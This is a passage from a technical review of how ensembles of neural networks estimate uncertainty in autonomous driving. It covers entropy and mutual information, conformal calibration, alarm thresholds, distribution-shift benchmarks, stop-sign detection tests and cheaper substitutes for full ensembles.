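Software that uses only the average would treat all three cases alike. Five outputs of 0.5 might come from a figure half hidden behind a van, where the car needs a better view. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 suggest that the networks learned different rules from the same data, and training on more examples of such scenes might resolve the disagreement. The car should not assume that the crossing is clear in any of these cases, but an alarm based only on mutual information would not go off for the five outputs of 0.5. The entropy of the average is a better basis for deciding when to slow down, while mutual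 information can help developers choose which recordings to label next.

Other measures use the same outputs but give different numbers. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists several measures of epistemic uncertainty modeled on mutual information. One reverses the direction of the divergence, measuring from the average to each member, and gives 1.29 nats for the last ensemble in the table, where mutual information gives 0.51. Another approach compares the members with one another instead of with their average, and the average divergence over all pairs in the same example is 1.80 nats. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports the argument for this approach, which is that the usual split relies on the assumption that the ensemble's average is the true predictive distribution, and a small ensemble cannot guarantee this. Because the measures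 differ in scale, a threshold that works for one does not carry over to another.

The simplest measure of disagreement is the proportion of pairs of members whose top classes differ. It doesn't account for confidence. In a two-class task, two members that give the same class probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing, while two that give it 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing.

### Trajectories

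A predicted position has two coordinates, so a covariance matrix describes its spread, giving the variance in each direction and the covariance between them. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calculates this matrix for every time step of a vehicle's predicted path. Developers who want a single score can add the two variances at the final position, where paths usually differ most.

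This score can be high even when the members have learned the same thing. Suppose all five members have learned that 60% of drivers at a junction go straight on and 40% turn, and each outputs one path drawn from those options. If three paths go straight on and two end 12 metres to the side, the standard deviation of the sideways position is 5.9 metres. That spread is aleatoric, since the members all assign the same probabilities to what the driver might do. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that one past trajectory can lead to several plausible futures.

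In a better method, every member outputs several routes with a probability for each. The software can then match the routes across members and compare the probabilities separately from the positions along each route. If every member gives 60% to going straight on, the mutual information about the route is zero. If one member gives 95% and the others 60%, they disagree about the driver's intention. If they differ only in where the car will be along the turn, they disagree about its speed or line. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation within a single network, which outputs uncertainty about positions and route probabilities in one pass.

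The same problem affects the car's own plans. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that generates many possible plans for one scene. The plans' speeds varied most around traffic lights and unpredictable road users, and the researchers interpret this variation as at least partly aleatoric. They also found that variance missed detail in the distribution of speeds, and suggested entropy as an alternative. For example, if half the plans stop and half continue at 10 m/s, the standard deviation is 5 m/s, but plans scattered around 5 m/s can have the same standard deviation without representing a choice between stopping and going.

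Some of the sideways spread in that planner arose because the system received the next target point on its route but no instruction beyond it, so nothing guided the plans past that point. Other planner ensembles measure disagreement by comparing the likelihood that each member gives to the same plan, or the action values that each member outputs.

### Sampling error in small ensembles

The members of a deep ensemble are a small sample of the networks that their training procedure could produce, so their spread only estimates the spread across all such networks. If the outputs of all those networks follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample standard deviation of five members. (The sample standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five, to correct for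 the small sample.) For example, estimates of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres have a sample standard deviation of 1.6 metres, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.9 and 4.5 metres. With ten members, the interval narrows to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the sample value.

Small ensembles are also likely to miss minority outputs. Suppose a tenth of the networks in the population would detect a cyclist whom the others miss. An ensemble of five has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of containing none of those networks, in which case its members would agree that the road is clear. With ten members the chance is still 35%. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that training costs usually limit deep ensembles to five to ten members, and expect this to distort estimates of epistemic uncertainty in particular.

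More images of the same scene do little to reduce this error, because the same few networks process all of them. The confidence interval also doesn't apply to an N-version system, because its members are not random draws from one population.

### From a score to an alarm

Developers set a disagreement threshold, and any frame (one camera image) that scores above it triggers an alarm. A frame counts as hazardous here if the ensemble's output would lead to a dangerous action. The detection rate is the proportion of hazardous frames that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of safe frames that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

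A detector with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is hazardous, the detection rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. In a million frames, the detector flags 95 of the 100 hazardous frames and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or 0.94%. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 safe frames while the detection rate stayed at 95%.

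The right response to an alarm depends on how often such alarms are real. A car can ease off the accelerator for an alarm that is real 1% of the time, but a passenger who gets a takeover request every ten seconds will soon stop paying attention. Developers can set a low disagreement threshold for mild actions and a much higher one for stopping or handing over control.

Requiring an alarm to persist over several frames has a limited effect on false alarms, because successive frames are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error. If nine out of ten false alarms continue into the next frame, requiring three in a row reduces a 1% rate only to 0.81%. If errors in successive frames were independent, the rate would fall to one in a million. At ten frames a second, the three-frame requirement delays a real alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres. Persistence helps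 most against brief glitches, such as a reflection that appears in a single image.

Retention curves let developers compare uncertainty scores without choosing a threshold. Developers sort the frames by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones step by step, and plot the error rate on the frames that remain. Suppose an ensemble makes 50 errors in 1,000 frames, and 40 of them are in the 100 most uncertain frames. Removing those 100 frames reduces the error rate on the rest from 5% to 1.1%. A score unrelated to the errors would leave the rate at about 5%, while a perfect score would bring it to zero after 50 frames were removed.

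Researchers often summarise the error-retention curve by the area beneath it, which depends on both the network's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty score. A more accurate network therefore has a lower curve even if its uncertainty score is useless. The area also includes parts of the curve that a car can never use. If the fallback can handle only one frame in a thousand, the relevant measure is the error rate at 99.9% retention.

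### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold or range from measured errors, without assuming a normal distribution. Developers take labelled frames that were not used in training, divide the error in each frame's combined distance by the ensemble's standard deviation for that frame, and sort the results. With 999 frames and a target of 95%, they take the 950th smallest value. If that value is 2.6, the software gives each new distance a range of 2.6 standard deviations either side. The range for the headway example would be 37 ± 16.5 metres, but it would be much narrower if the members agreed closely.

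The method works because, if the new frame comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds for any network and any shape of error distribution, but it fails if the new frame comes from conditions that are rare or absent in the calibration set. Neighbouring frames from one drive are also too similar to count as separate examples.

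Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all frames. If 2% of frames are foggy, the ranges could contain the true distance in 96% of clear frames but only 46% of foggy ones and still meet the target.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for known changes in the mix of inputs by weighting each calibration frame. The weight is how common such inputs are in the new conditions divided by how common they are in the calibration set. If fog makes up 2% of the calibration frames but 40% of frames on a coastal route, each foggy frame has a weight of 20 and each clear one about 0.6. The correction requires good estimates of these weights and assumes that the relationship between images and distances has not changed. With 999 calibration frames, it would depend heavily on about 20 foggy ones, and it cannot help with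 snow if the calibration set contains none.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjusted the range as new results arrive. Let α be the intended miss rate and αₜ the setting used at step t. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run miss rate approaches α however the data change. With these values it must be within about one percentage point of 5% after 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes at ten steps a second.

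That guarantee can hold even if many misses occur together as a car enters a fog bank, as long as there are enough successes elsewhere. The method also requires the true answer soon after each prediction. A car can check a forecast of another vehicle's path a few seconds later, but it may never get the true answer for a pedestrian whom all its sensors missed.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

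Disagreement would be especially useful if it could be used to estimate a network's error rate without labelled data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. They found that the share of images on which two networks disagreed was close to their error rate, although two networks with the same error rate could disagree on anything from 0% of the images to twice that rate. On one set of small photographs, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images.

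Jiang and colleagues proved that two networks' disagreement rate and a single network's error rate are equal on average if the ensemble is well calibrated on the test data. When 90% of the possible networks detect an obstacle in a frame, two randomly chosen networks disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of such frames contain an obstacle, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. If only 60% of them contain an obstacle, the error rate rises to 0.42, but the disagreement rate is still 0.18.

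The result holds on average over a whole data set, so it cannot be used to identify which frames the networks get wrong. Disagreement was higher than error on many images and lower on many others, and these differences largely cancelled out. The researchers also tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches after training them on only one of these styles. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the disagreement and error rates stayed close except in three combinations of training and test style, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

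In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that the argument is circular. Developers need labelled data to check whether an ensemble is calibrated in new conditions, and with labelled data they could measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also found that deep ensembles become less well calibrated as their members disagree more, which makes the estimate less reliable in the conditions where developers most need it. Jiang and colleagues noted the circularity as a caveat in the final version of their paper.

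Baek and colleagues took a less direct approach in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), comparing many networks on familiar and shifted data. When the networks' accuracies on the two data sets fell on a straight line, the agreement rates between pairs of networks usually fell on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data. In a simplified example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of ordinary frames and 78% of snowy ones, and another pair on 95% and 84%. A network with 92% accuracy on ordinary frames should then have about 80% accuracy in snow. Baek and colleagues did not claim that the pattern is universal, but developers can check whether the agreement rates form a line. A company could use this method to decide whether its networks are ready for a new city, but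 it does not help a car decide whether to brake for a particular shape in the road.

### The dispute over mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the entropy split but dispute its interpretation. They argue that mutual information measures conflict between members, whereas epistemic uncertainty should measure ignorance. Statisticians often take an even spread of probabilities from 0 to 1 to represent complete ignorance, yet if a large ensemble's probabilities for a pedestrian are spread this way, mutual information accounts for only 28% of the total entropy. If half the members output 0 and the other half 1, the share rises to 100%, even though these outputs exclude every probability in between.

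Their experiments with ensembles of ten image classifiers showed related problems. When they reduced the images to about three by three pixels, accuracy collapsed and mean entropy rose, but mutual information stayed very low. With more training data, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty often fell, although the randomness in the task had not changed.

Part of the dispute is about whether the same spread in predictions should always mean the same epistemic uncertainty. Two members with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have mutual information of 0.02 nats, while two with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.99, which are just as far apart, have 0.06. Wimmer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should not depend on where the probabilities lie if their spread is the same. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that with plenty of data, mutual information is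 roughly the variance of the predicted probability p divided by 2p(1 − p). They find this reasonable because more data should help a great deal when the true outcome is nearly certain but the predictions still vary. Driving provides a practical argument for their view too, since lowering the probability that a lane is clear from 0.99 to 0.79 raises the chance of an obstacle from 1% to 21%.

Jain and Bates also investigated what a deep ensemble's mutual information captures. In tests on photographs, skin images and news articles, they compared the variation caused by random training with the variation caused by resampling the training data. Resampling caused between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much variation as random training, and the deep ensembles' estimates closely followed the variation from random training. This supports using deep ensembles, since they capture the larger component. However,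 the theory assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives the true probabilities, which Jain and Bates acknowledge may be unrealistic for deep networks. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) attaches a similar condition to mutual information. Jain and Bates do not claim that mutual information is the best measure.

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) rejects that assumption as a basis for safety decisions, because epistemic uncertainty includes systematic error as well as variation between networks, and current methods leave out the systematic error. Suppose that every member overestimates the distance to low trailers by 3 metres, and that the true measurement noise has a variance of 1. A network that learns its own variance from these errors will output about 3² + 1 = 10. The members' means agree, so the usual split assigns the whole 10 to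 aleatoric uncertainty. A developer might conclude that more data on trailers would not help, when it could correct the error. In the paper's experiment with a deep ensemble on artificial data, the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic estimate stayed low where the networks had failed to learn a rapidly changing curve.

Disagreement between members may add little information beyond a single network's confidence. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared familiar and out-of-distribution inputs for which individual networks were equally uncertain, and found that the variance between members was no higher for the out-of-distribution inputs. To justify an ensemble's extra computation, a developer should therefore test whether disagreement helps detect hazards that one member's entropy would miss.

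Some researchers have responded by changing the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calculates uncertainty separately for each class, which suits driving because a disagreement about pedestrians matters more than most others. No measure has settled the argument, but a car can use a score that separates the two kinds of uncertainty imperfectly, as long as the score is high before dangerous errors. Developers can check that on labelled recordings.

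### Agreement during a shared failure

Measures based on class probabilities, like the spread of distance estimates, miss errors that all members share. If a pedestrian is lying in the road and all five members put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.01, the mutual information is zero and even the entropy of the average prediction is only 0.06 nats.

Chavare's bumper-beam experiment shows that agreement between members can be misleading. The ensemble was more accurate than the dropout network, with an average error of 2.9% against 4.5%. But its range of two standard deviations contained the true displacement at only 42% of the time steps, instead of about 95%. In two of the five test simulations, nine of the ten members were almost identical and had the same systematic error, so the range contained the true value only 5% or 6% of the time. In the other three, the figure was 65% to 67% because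 the tenth member had trained badly and its poor predictions widened the range.

The members' own variances can expose a shared error that was present in the training data, as in the trailer example, but not one that first appears in new conditions. Similarly, conformal calibration can widen a range only for errors that appear in the calibration data.

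## Tests on recorded data when conditions change

An open-loop test runs networks on recorded data, so their outputs do not affect what happens next. Researchers can repeat such a test cheaply and give every method the same images. Many have used these tests to check whether ensembles keep their advantages under distribution shift.

The best-known early comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, published by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues in 2019. They trained classifiers on clean images, including ImageNet photographs, and tested them on copies corrupted with blur, noise or altered colours. As the corruption increased, calibration got worse for every method, but deep ensembles generally stayed more accurate and better calibrated than single networks or Monte Carlo dropout. Ensembles of five networks provided most of the benefit. Correcting a network's probabilities with held-back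 clean images helped on clean test images but stopped working under even mild corruption.

Results on artificially corrupted data may poorly predict performance on real roads. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) cites research by Taori and colleagues that found little or no correlation between the effects of artificial and natural shifts in data. The paper's own benchmark uses driving images and includes both kinds of shift.

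### Snow, rain, fog and unusual objects

The benchmark consists of crops from driving recordings, each showing one main object. Diet and colleagues trained networks on 25,248 crops from American roads to assign the object to one of seven classes, such as car, pedestrian and traffic light. They trained other networks to draw a box around the object. The test sets included recordings from Karlsruhe in Germany; recordings from the Waterloo region of Canada, mostly in snowfall; and American crops with simulated rain or fog. A set of corner cases contained objects such as concrete mixers and seated people, which belong to familiar classes but look unlike the training examples.

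The researchers compared a single network, a deep ensemble of five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout using twenty runs per image. They tried three architectures, and the table gives classification error rates for the most robust, ConvNeXt-Tiny.

| Test images | Single network | Ensemble of five | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American crops | 5.2% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Karlsruhe* | 3.5% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
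| Real snow and rain* | 7.2% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Light fog (simulated) | 8.8% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Corner cases* | 10.5% | 8.7% | 14.6% |
| Light rain (simulated) | 15.0% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| Heavy fog (simulated) | 17.0% | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| Heavy rain (simulated) | 27.1% | 22.5% | 30.3% |

*These sets contain only pedestrians and vehicles. The single network's error rate for those two groups on ordinary crops was 4.9%.

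The ensemble of five networks made the fewest errors in every condition. It made 40% fewer errors than the single network in real bad weather, but only 7% fewer in heavy fog. In heavy rain, its error rate was more than four times the single network's rate in ordinary conditions. Dropout did worse than the single network in four of the eight tests.

The training data may explain part of this pattern. They included 1,950 crops with snow but only 36 with fog, so they represented heavy fog much less well than a Canadian winter. They also included 1,896 crops with rain, yet simulated heavy rain caused the most errors. The simulated rain may have been much heavier than the rain in the training data, or the image filter may have made it look unrealistic.

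Diet and colleagues measured calibration by grouping outputs with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ensemble's gap was 1.1 percentage points on ordinary crops and 1.3 in heavy rain, while the single network's grew from 1.1 to 3.2. The ensemble's confidence therefore fell by roughly as much as its accuracy, which a car needs in order to slow down when its classifier becomes unreliable. The ensemble was less well calibrated on corner cases, with a gap of 4.4 points, although it made far fewer errors there than in heavy rain. Its confidence may therefore be a more useful warning in heavy rain than when the car has a clear view of an unusual vehicle.

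Ensembles usually predicted slightly more accurate boxes than the other methods, but dropout gave better-calibrated estimates of the boxes' uncertainty in eight of nine tests. The standard measure of box accuracy is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. On ordinary crops, the ensemble averaged 0.867 and the single network 0.858. In heavy rain the two were practically equal, at 0.768 and 0.769. The ensemble's calibration error on ordinary crops was 0.299, compared with 0.171 for dropout. The ensemble was better calibrated only in heavy rain, where its error was 0.281 and dropout's was 0.296.

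The ensemble's log loss on the Karlsruhe images was 33.9, compared with 6.4 for dropout, probably because its five boxes were too close together. The box networks output four coordinates without a variance, so the ensemble's estimated uncertainty came entirely from the spread between its members. A loss that high usually means that errors were many times larger than the estimated uncertainty. A car that used this spread to set its safety margin would leave too little room. Members that also output their own variances, as in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' original method, might have done better.

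### Forecasts in unfamiliar cities

Forecasts of how traffic will move must be tested on scenes rather than crops of single objects. *Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) includes a large collection of scenes recorded by the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. A network receives five seconds of a scene and predicts where a vehicle will go in the next five. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. Some test scenes match these conditions, while others come from elsewhere in Russia, from Israel and from the United States, and include rain and snow. These shifts are natural, but a change of city can alter road layout, driving habits and weather at once.

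Malinin and colleagues used ensembles of up to five networks as baselines, adapting them from robust imitative planning, a method for driving with an ensemble of planners. They scored the ensembles with retention curves over a mixture of familiar and shifted scenes. Errors were higher in the shifted scenes, and adding networks reduced errors but did not close the gap between familiar and shifted scenes.

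A warning improves the retention-curve score only if it helps to find bad forecasts. A network might predict traffic well on a straight, empty road in Tel Aviv, and flagging that scene just because the city is new would use the fallback unnecessarily. The same network might fail at a familiar Moscow junction where a driver reverses out of a side street. A useful uncertainty score should flag that case, which a detector of unfamiliar locations would miss.

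### Switching to another predictor

Even when a warning is correct, the car needs something better to rely on. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) tested a system that switched between two ways of predicting other vehicles' paths. By default, it used a neural network trained directly on recorded traffic. The alternative assumed that drivers want to make progress, avoid collisions and obey stop signs, and calculated a path that served those goals. This method was less accurate in familiar traffic, but its accuracy changed little in new conditions.

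The researchers built the ensemble by training five copies of the network from different random starting weights. They took each copy's most probable path and calculated the variance of the five end points in two directions. If the larger variance exceeded a threshold, the system switched to the planning-based predictor.

The researchers changed the conditions in three ways. They trained on traffic leaving a roundabout by one exit and tested on all exits, trained on one map and tested on others, and added noise to the observed positions. They also tested a classifier trained to recognise bad predictions, and a monitor that compared the first five time steps of a prediction with what the other driver then did. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions, in metres.

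| Method | Familiar scenes | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.36–0.53 | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planning-based predictor only | 0.72–0.82 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch when the ensemble disagrees | 0.39–0.55 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Switch when the classifier rejects a prediction | 0.35–0.54 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switch after five observed steps | 0.32–0.49 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |

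Under changed conditions, switching to the planning-based predictor whenever the networks disagreed removed much of the network's error. But in two of the three experiments, this switching did worse than using that predictor all the time, because the networks often agreed on a wrong path. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training procedure may lead networks to similar solutions even when they start from different weights. Eckhardt and Lee's model of redundant software would predict such shared failures.

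The comparison with the planning-based predictor is somewhat harsh because every test scene was shifted, which would not be known in advance on the road. If 95% of scenes were familiar and 5% had new exits, the average error would be 0.65 metres for the network alone, 0.72 for the planning-based predictor and 0.58 for switching on disagreement. Switching after five observed steps would have the lowest error, at 0.51, followed by the classifier at 0.54.

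The classifier did well because it examined the predicted path itself. It had learned from failures in the training data that a path was probably wrong if it left the road or failed to stop at a stop sign. It could miss a wrong path that looked plausible. The monitor could catch such a mistake, but only after the other driver had moved. With 30 observed steps it identified every bad prediction, but by then the whole predicted period had passed. A car could run both checks alongside an ensemble, since they use different evidence.

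These predictors were simple even for 2021, and the system gave them each vehicle's route. The ensemble's results also depended heavily on how Sun and colleagues measured disagreement. A current ensemble might therefore be better at triggering a switch than the one they tested, but the experiments still show that developers should compare it with simpler checks.

### Agreement on a missed stop sign

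*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used an ensemble to find conditions that make detection unreliable. Its five members came from three families of object detector but had all trained on the same collection of photographs. The researchers ran them mainly on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, as a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and placed objects in front of or behind the sign. The first set of tests contained 972 combinations, and a second, harsher set 1,056.

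The researchers required the members' average probability for the sign to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance, which they set at 25.55 metres for a dry road. The average met this requirement in many scenarios, and the spread between members narrowed as the car approached. Among the weather and light settings, fog and a low sun degraded the results most. Objects near the sign also affected the results. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average was still almost zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. The members disagreed widely over much of the final approach, when it was already too late for a comfortable stop.

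Sometimes the networks did not disagree enough to give a warning. In a test with an altered sign in good light, the average probability fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the spread narrowed. The problem was clearer in a test with a real car, in which a person stood partly in front of the sign while a human drove towards it at 25 mph. From 39 metres to the stopping distance of 19 metres, all five networks gave the sign a probability near zero. The average passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

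This narrowing occurs partly because probabilities cannot fall below zero. If the average of five probabilities is 0.15, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.36, and if the average is 0.02, it cannot exceed 0.14. One detector with a probability of 0.75 and four with zero would give an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The average can therefore be low even when one detector has found the sign, so the car's software should check the highest individual probability as well as the average and the spread.

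In another real-world run, at 10 mph, the average rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high for most of the approach. At about 10 metres it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15, and the members disagreed strongly. The average recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Software that used only the latest image might have cancelled braking it had already begun. Storing the detection for a second or two would have prevented this.

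The study supports using an ensemble to search for difficult conditions before a car goes on the road. It provides less evidence for using disagreement among the networks as an alarm while driving. Every scenario contained a stop sign, so the tests could not measure how often the ensemble would raise a false alarm on a road without a stop sign. Also, only two runs used a real car.

### Several networks or more computation?

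Five networks need about five times as much computation as one, so a fair comparison should include a single larger network, which might use the extra computation just as well. Abe and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). When a larger network was as accurate as an ensemble on familiar images, it was usually about as accurate on shifted images too, and its uncertainty estimates there were about as good. Ensembles did improve on their individual members, but they handled distribution shift no better than their accuracy on familiar images would predict.

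In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024), Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss studied a simplified kind of network and proved that an infinitely large ensemble of sufficiently large members gives the same outputs as one infinitely wide network. They argue that disagreement among the ensemble's members reflects how the output would change with a larger network, which is not the usual meaning of uncertainty.

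However, *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that several small image classifiers could be more accurate than one large network while using less computation. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' result, which concerns how robust equally accurate systems are, not how much computation they need to reach that accuracy. Neither result settles the case for an N-version system, because a larger camera network cannot replace lidar measurements when the camera is blinded.

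A larger network is not always more robust. Of the three architectures that Diet and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 was the least robust to distribution shift, although it has 25.6 million weights, almost five times as many as EfficientNet-B0. Developers who compare an ensemble with a larger network therefore need to choose that network well.

*NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a small, recent example. It presents a method for training an end-to-end planner that compresses each camera image into 16 tokens, short lists of numbers that the rest of the planner uses. During training, an extra component has to reconstruct hidden parts of the image from those tokens, which encourages the network to keep useful details. Developers remove this component after training, so it adds no computation in the car.

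Li and colleagues entered the planner in a challenge run by the robotaxi company Waymo. Human raters had scored several possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A plan receives the score of the nearest rated path, reduced if the plan is too far from that path. Two copies of the planner, trained with different random seeds, scored 7.998 and 7.945. The researchers combined the copies by pooling their candidate paths and choosing the one with the best predicted score, which avoids the risk of averaging two safe plans into an unsafe one. The combined system scored 8.046 and needed about twice as much computation as one copy.

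The gain over the better copy was 0.048, slightly less than the difference between the two copies. With only one pair of seeds, it is hard to tell how much of that gain another pair would reproduce. The average position error over five seconds fell from 2.76 to 2.64 metres. Scores rose in scenes with cyclists and pedestrians but fell from 8.95 to 8.82 in construction zones. A developer would have to decide whether the improvements justify the lower score in construction zones and twice the computation.

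Changing the training brought a much larger gain. A matching planner without the reconstruction task scored 7.715, so the task added 0.284 without adding computation in the car. Li and colleagues also tried larger single networks in shorter training runs on a different set of scenes. A larger image network lowered the score slightly, from 7.974 to 7.949. Keeping 32 tokens per camera instead of 16 raised it from 7.974 to 8.053. The 16 extra tokens add only about half a percent to the 2,940 small patches the network already processes for each image.

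The test scenes and training times differed, so these results can't be compared directly with the ensemble's gain, and none of the tests measured whether disagreement predicts errors. But the results suggest that developers should look for the part of a planner that loses information before adding a second copy. For this planner, a second network, a larger image network and more tokens had quite different effects, so the amount of extra computation predicted the benefit poorly.

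### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble requires training, memory and computing time. Training happens once, off the road, but the car must store every member and run them all within the time available for each decision. A substitute for an ensemble can reduce one of these requirements and increase another.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less training time and memory than an ensemble, but it is not necessarily faster in the car. In Diet and colleagues' tests, full dropout ran the network twenty times for each image, and the ensemble ran five. Developers can reduce the computation by applying dropout only to the head, the last few layers that turn image features into an output. The larger backbone, which extracts those features, then runs once per image, and the head runs twenty times.

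The best place for dropout depends on the task. When Diet and colleagues applied it directly after the backbone, classification became more robust in most conditions, but uncertainty estimates for boxes worsened under every kind of shift. Dropout just before the output layer gave the best-calibrated boxes, although they were usually a little less accurate than with full dropout. A detector that outputs both classes and boxes might therefore need different dropout settings for its two heads.

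A last-layer ensemble uses several trained heads on one backbone instead of random sampling. Klein studied a version trained with a repulsion term that penalises heads for giving outputs that are too similar. Developers can add such heads to an existing network and train far fewer weights than a full ensemble requires. This design ran fastest in Klein's comparison, which included Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Its weakness is the shared backbone, since an error there affects every head.

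The table shows how much these designs can differ. Its figures are illustrative and based on a backbone with 25 million weights that takes 10 milliseconds to run, a head with 1 million weights that takes 0.5 milliseconds, and a processor that runs everything in sequence.

| Design | Stored weights | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 26 million | 10.5 ms |
| Five separate networks | 130 million | 52.5 ms |
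| Dropout throughout, 20 runs | 26 million | 210 ms |
| Dropout in the head only, 20 runs | 26 million | 20 ms |
| Five heads on one backbone | 30 million | 12.5 ms |

A processor with spare capacity could run several members at once and reduce the delay, though not the total computation.

Shared-weight ensembles share more than a backbone. In one design, BatchEnsemble, all members use the same table of weights in each layer, but each member scales the table's rows and columns by its own factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared table holds a million weights and each member adds 2,000, so five members need 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million. Each member still processes the image separately, so the design saves much more memory than arithmetic.

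A packed ensemble divides one network into several narrower ones that run side by side without exchanging information. The arithmetic in a typical layer grows with the square of its width, so four members that are each half as wide as the original network need about as much arithmetic as the original (4 × ¼). All four produce their outputs in one pass, which suits graphics processors. However, the smaller members may each be less accurate, and narrow layers do not always use a processor efficiently.

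Distillation uses the full ensemble only during training. Developers train the ensemble first, then train a single network to reproduce its average output, and the car runs only that network. This can preserve some of the gain in accuracy, but the average does not show how far the members disagreed. Developers can also train the single network to reproduce the spread of the members' outputs, but it learns that spread from the examples used for distillation. It may not reproduce the disagreement that the original members would have shown on an unfamiliar trailer.

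*Mimir* uses one network, rather than several, to predict a point that the car should reach in four seconds and the likely error in each of the point's two coordinates. The rest of the planner gives the point less influence when the predicted error is large. This captures uncertainty that the network has learned to recognise, but there are no other networks whose disagreement could reveal that it has learned a wrong rule. Mimir also runs its slower module only once every two frames and extrapolates the point in between, which makes that module 1.6 times as fast.

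Some planners are fast enough to leave time for extra ensemble members, while others are not. According to *Mimir*, the earlier planner GoalFlow produces 12 plans a second, while DiffusionDrive produces 39. If two GoalFlow planners took turns on one processor, each would produce six plans a second, and a car moving at 30 m/s would travel 5 metres between plans instead of 2.5. Two DiffusionDrive planners would each still produce more than 19 plans a second. The same ensemble method could therefore be practical with one planner and too slow with another. These calculations assume that the car's processor is as fast as the one used in the tests.

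### What recorded data leave out

Recorded tests usually hide how long a planner takes to decide, because the next image is the same whether it takes a tenth of a second or ten seconds. They also prevent errors from building up. If a planner steers slightly towards the kerb, the next recorded image still comes from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane. The planner therefore never has to recover from its own mistake, and the test can't show whether its networks would disagree early enough to prevent the car from leaving the road.

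The value of a warning is equally hard to measure. Sun and colleagues tested whether switching predictors reduced prediction errors, but not whether it improved the car's driving. A smaller average error might not change the car's path, while a half-metre error at a crossing might determine whether it brakes. The recording also doesn't show how people would respond if the car braked. A pedestrian may wait or step out, and the driver behind may react too late.

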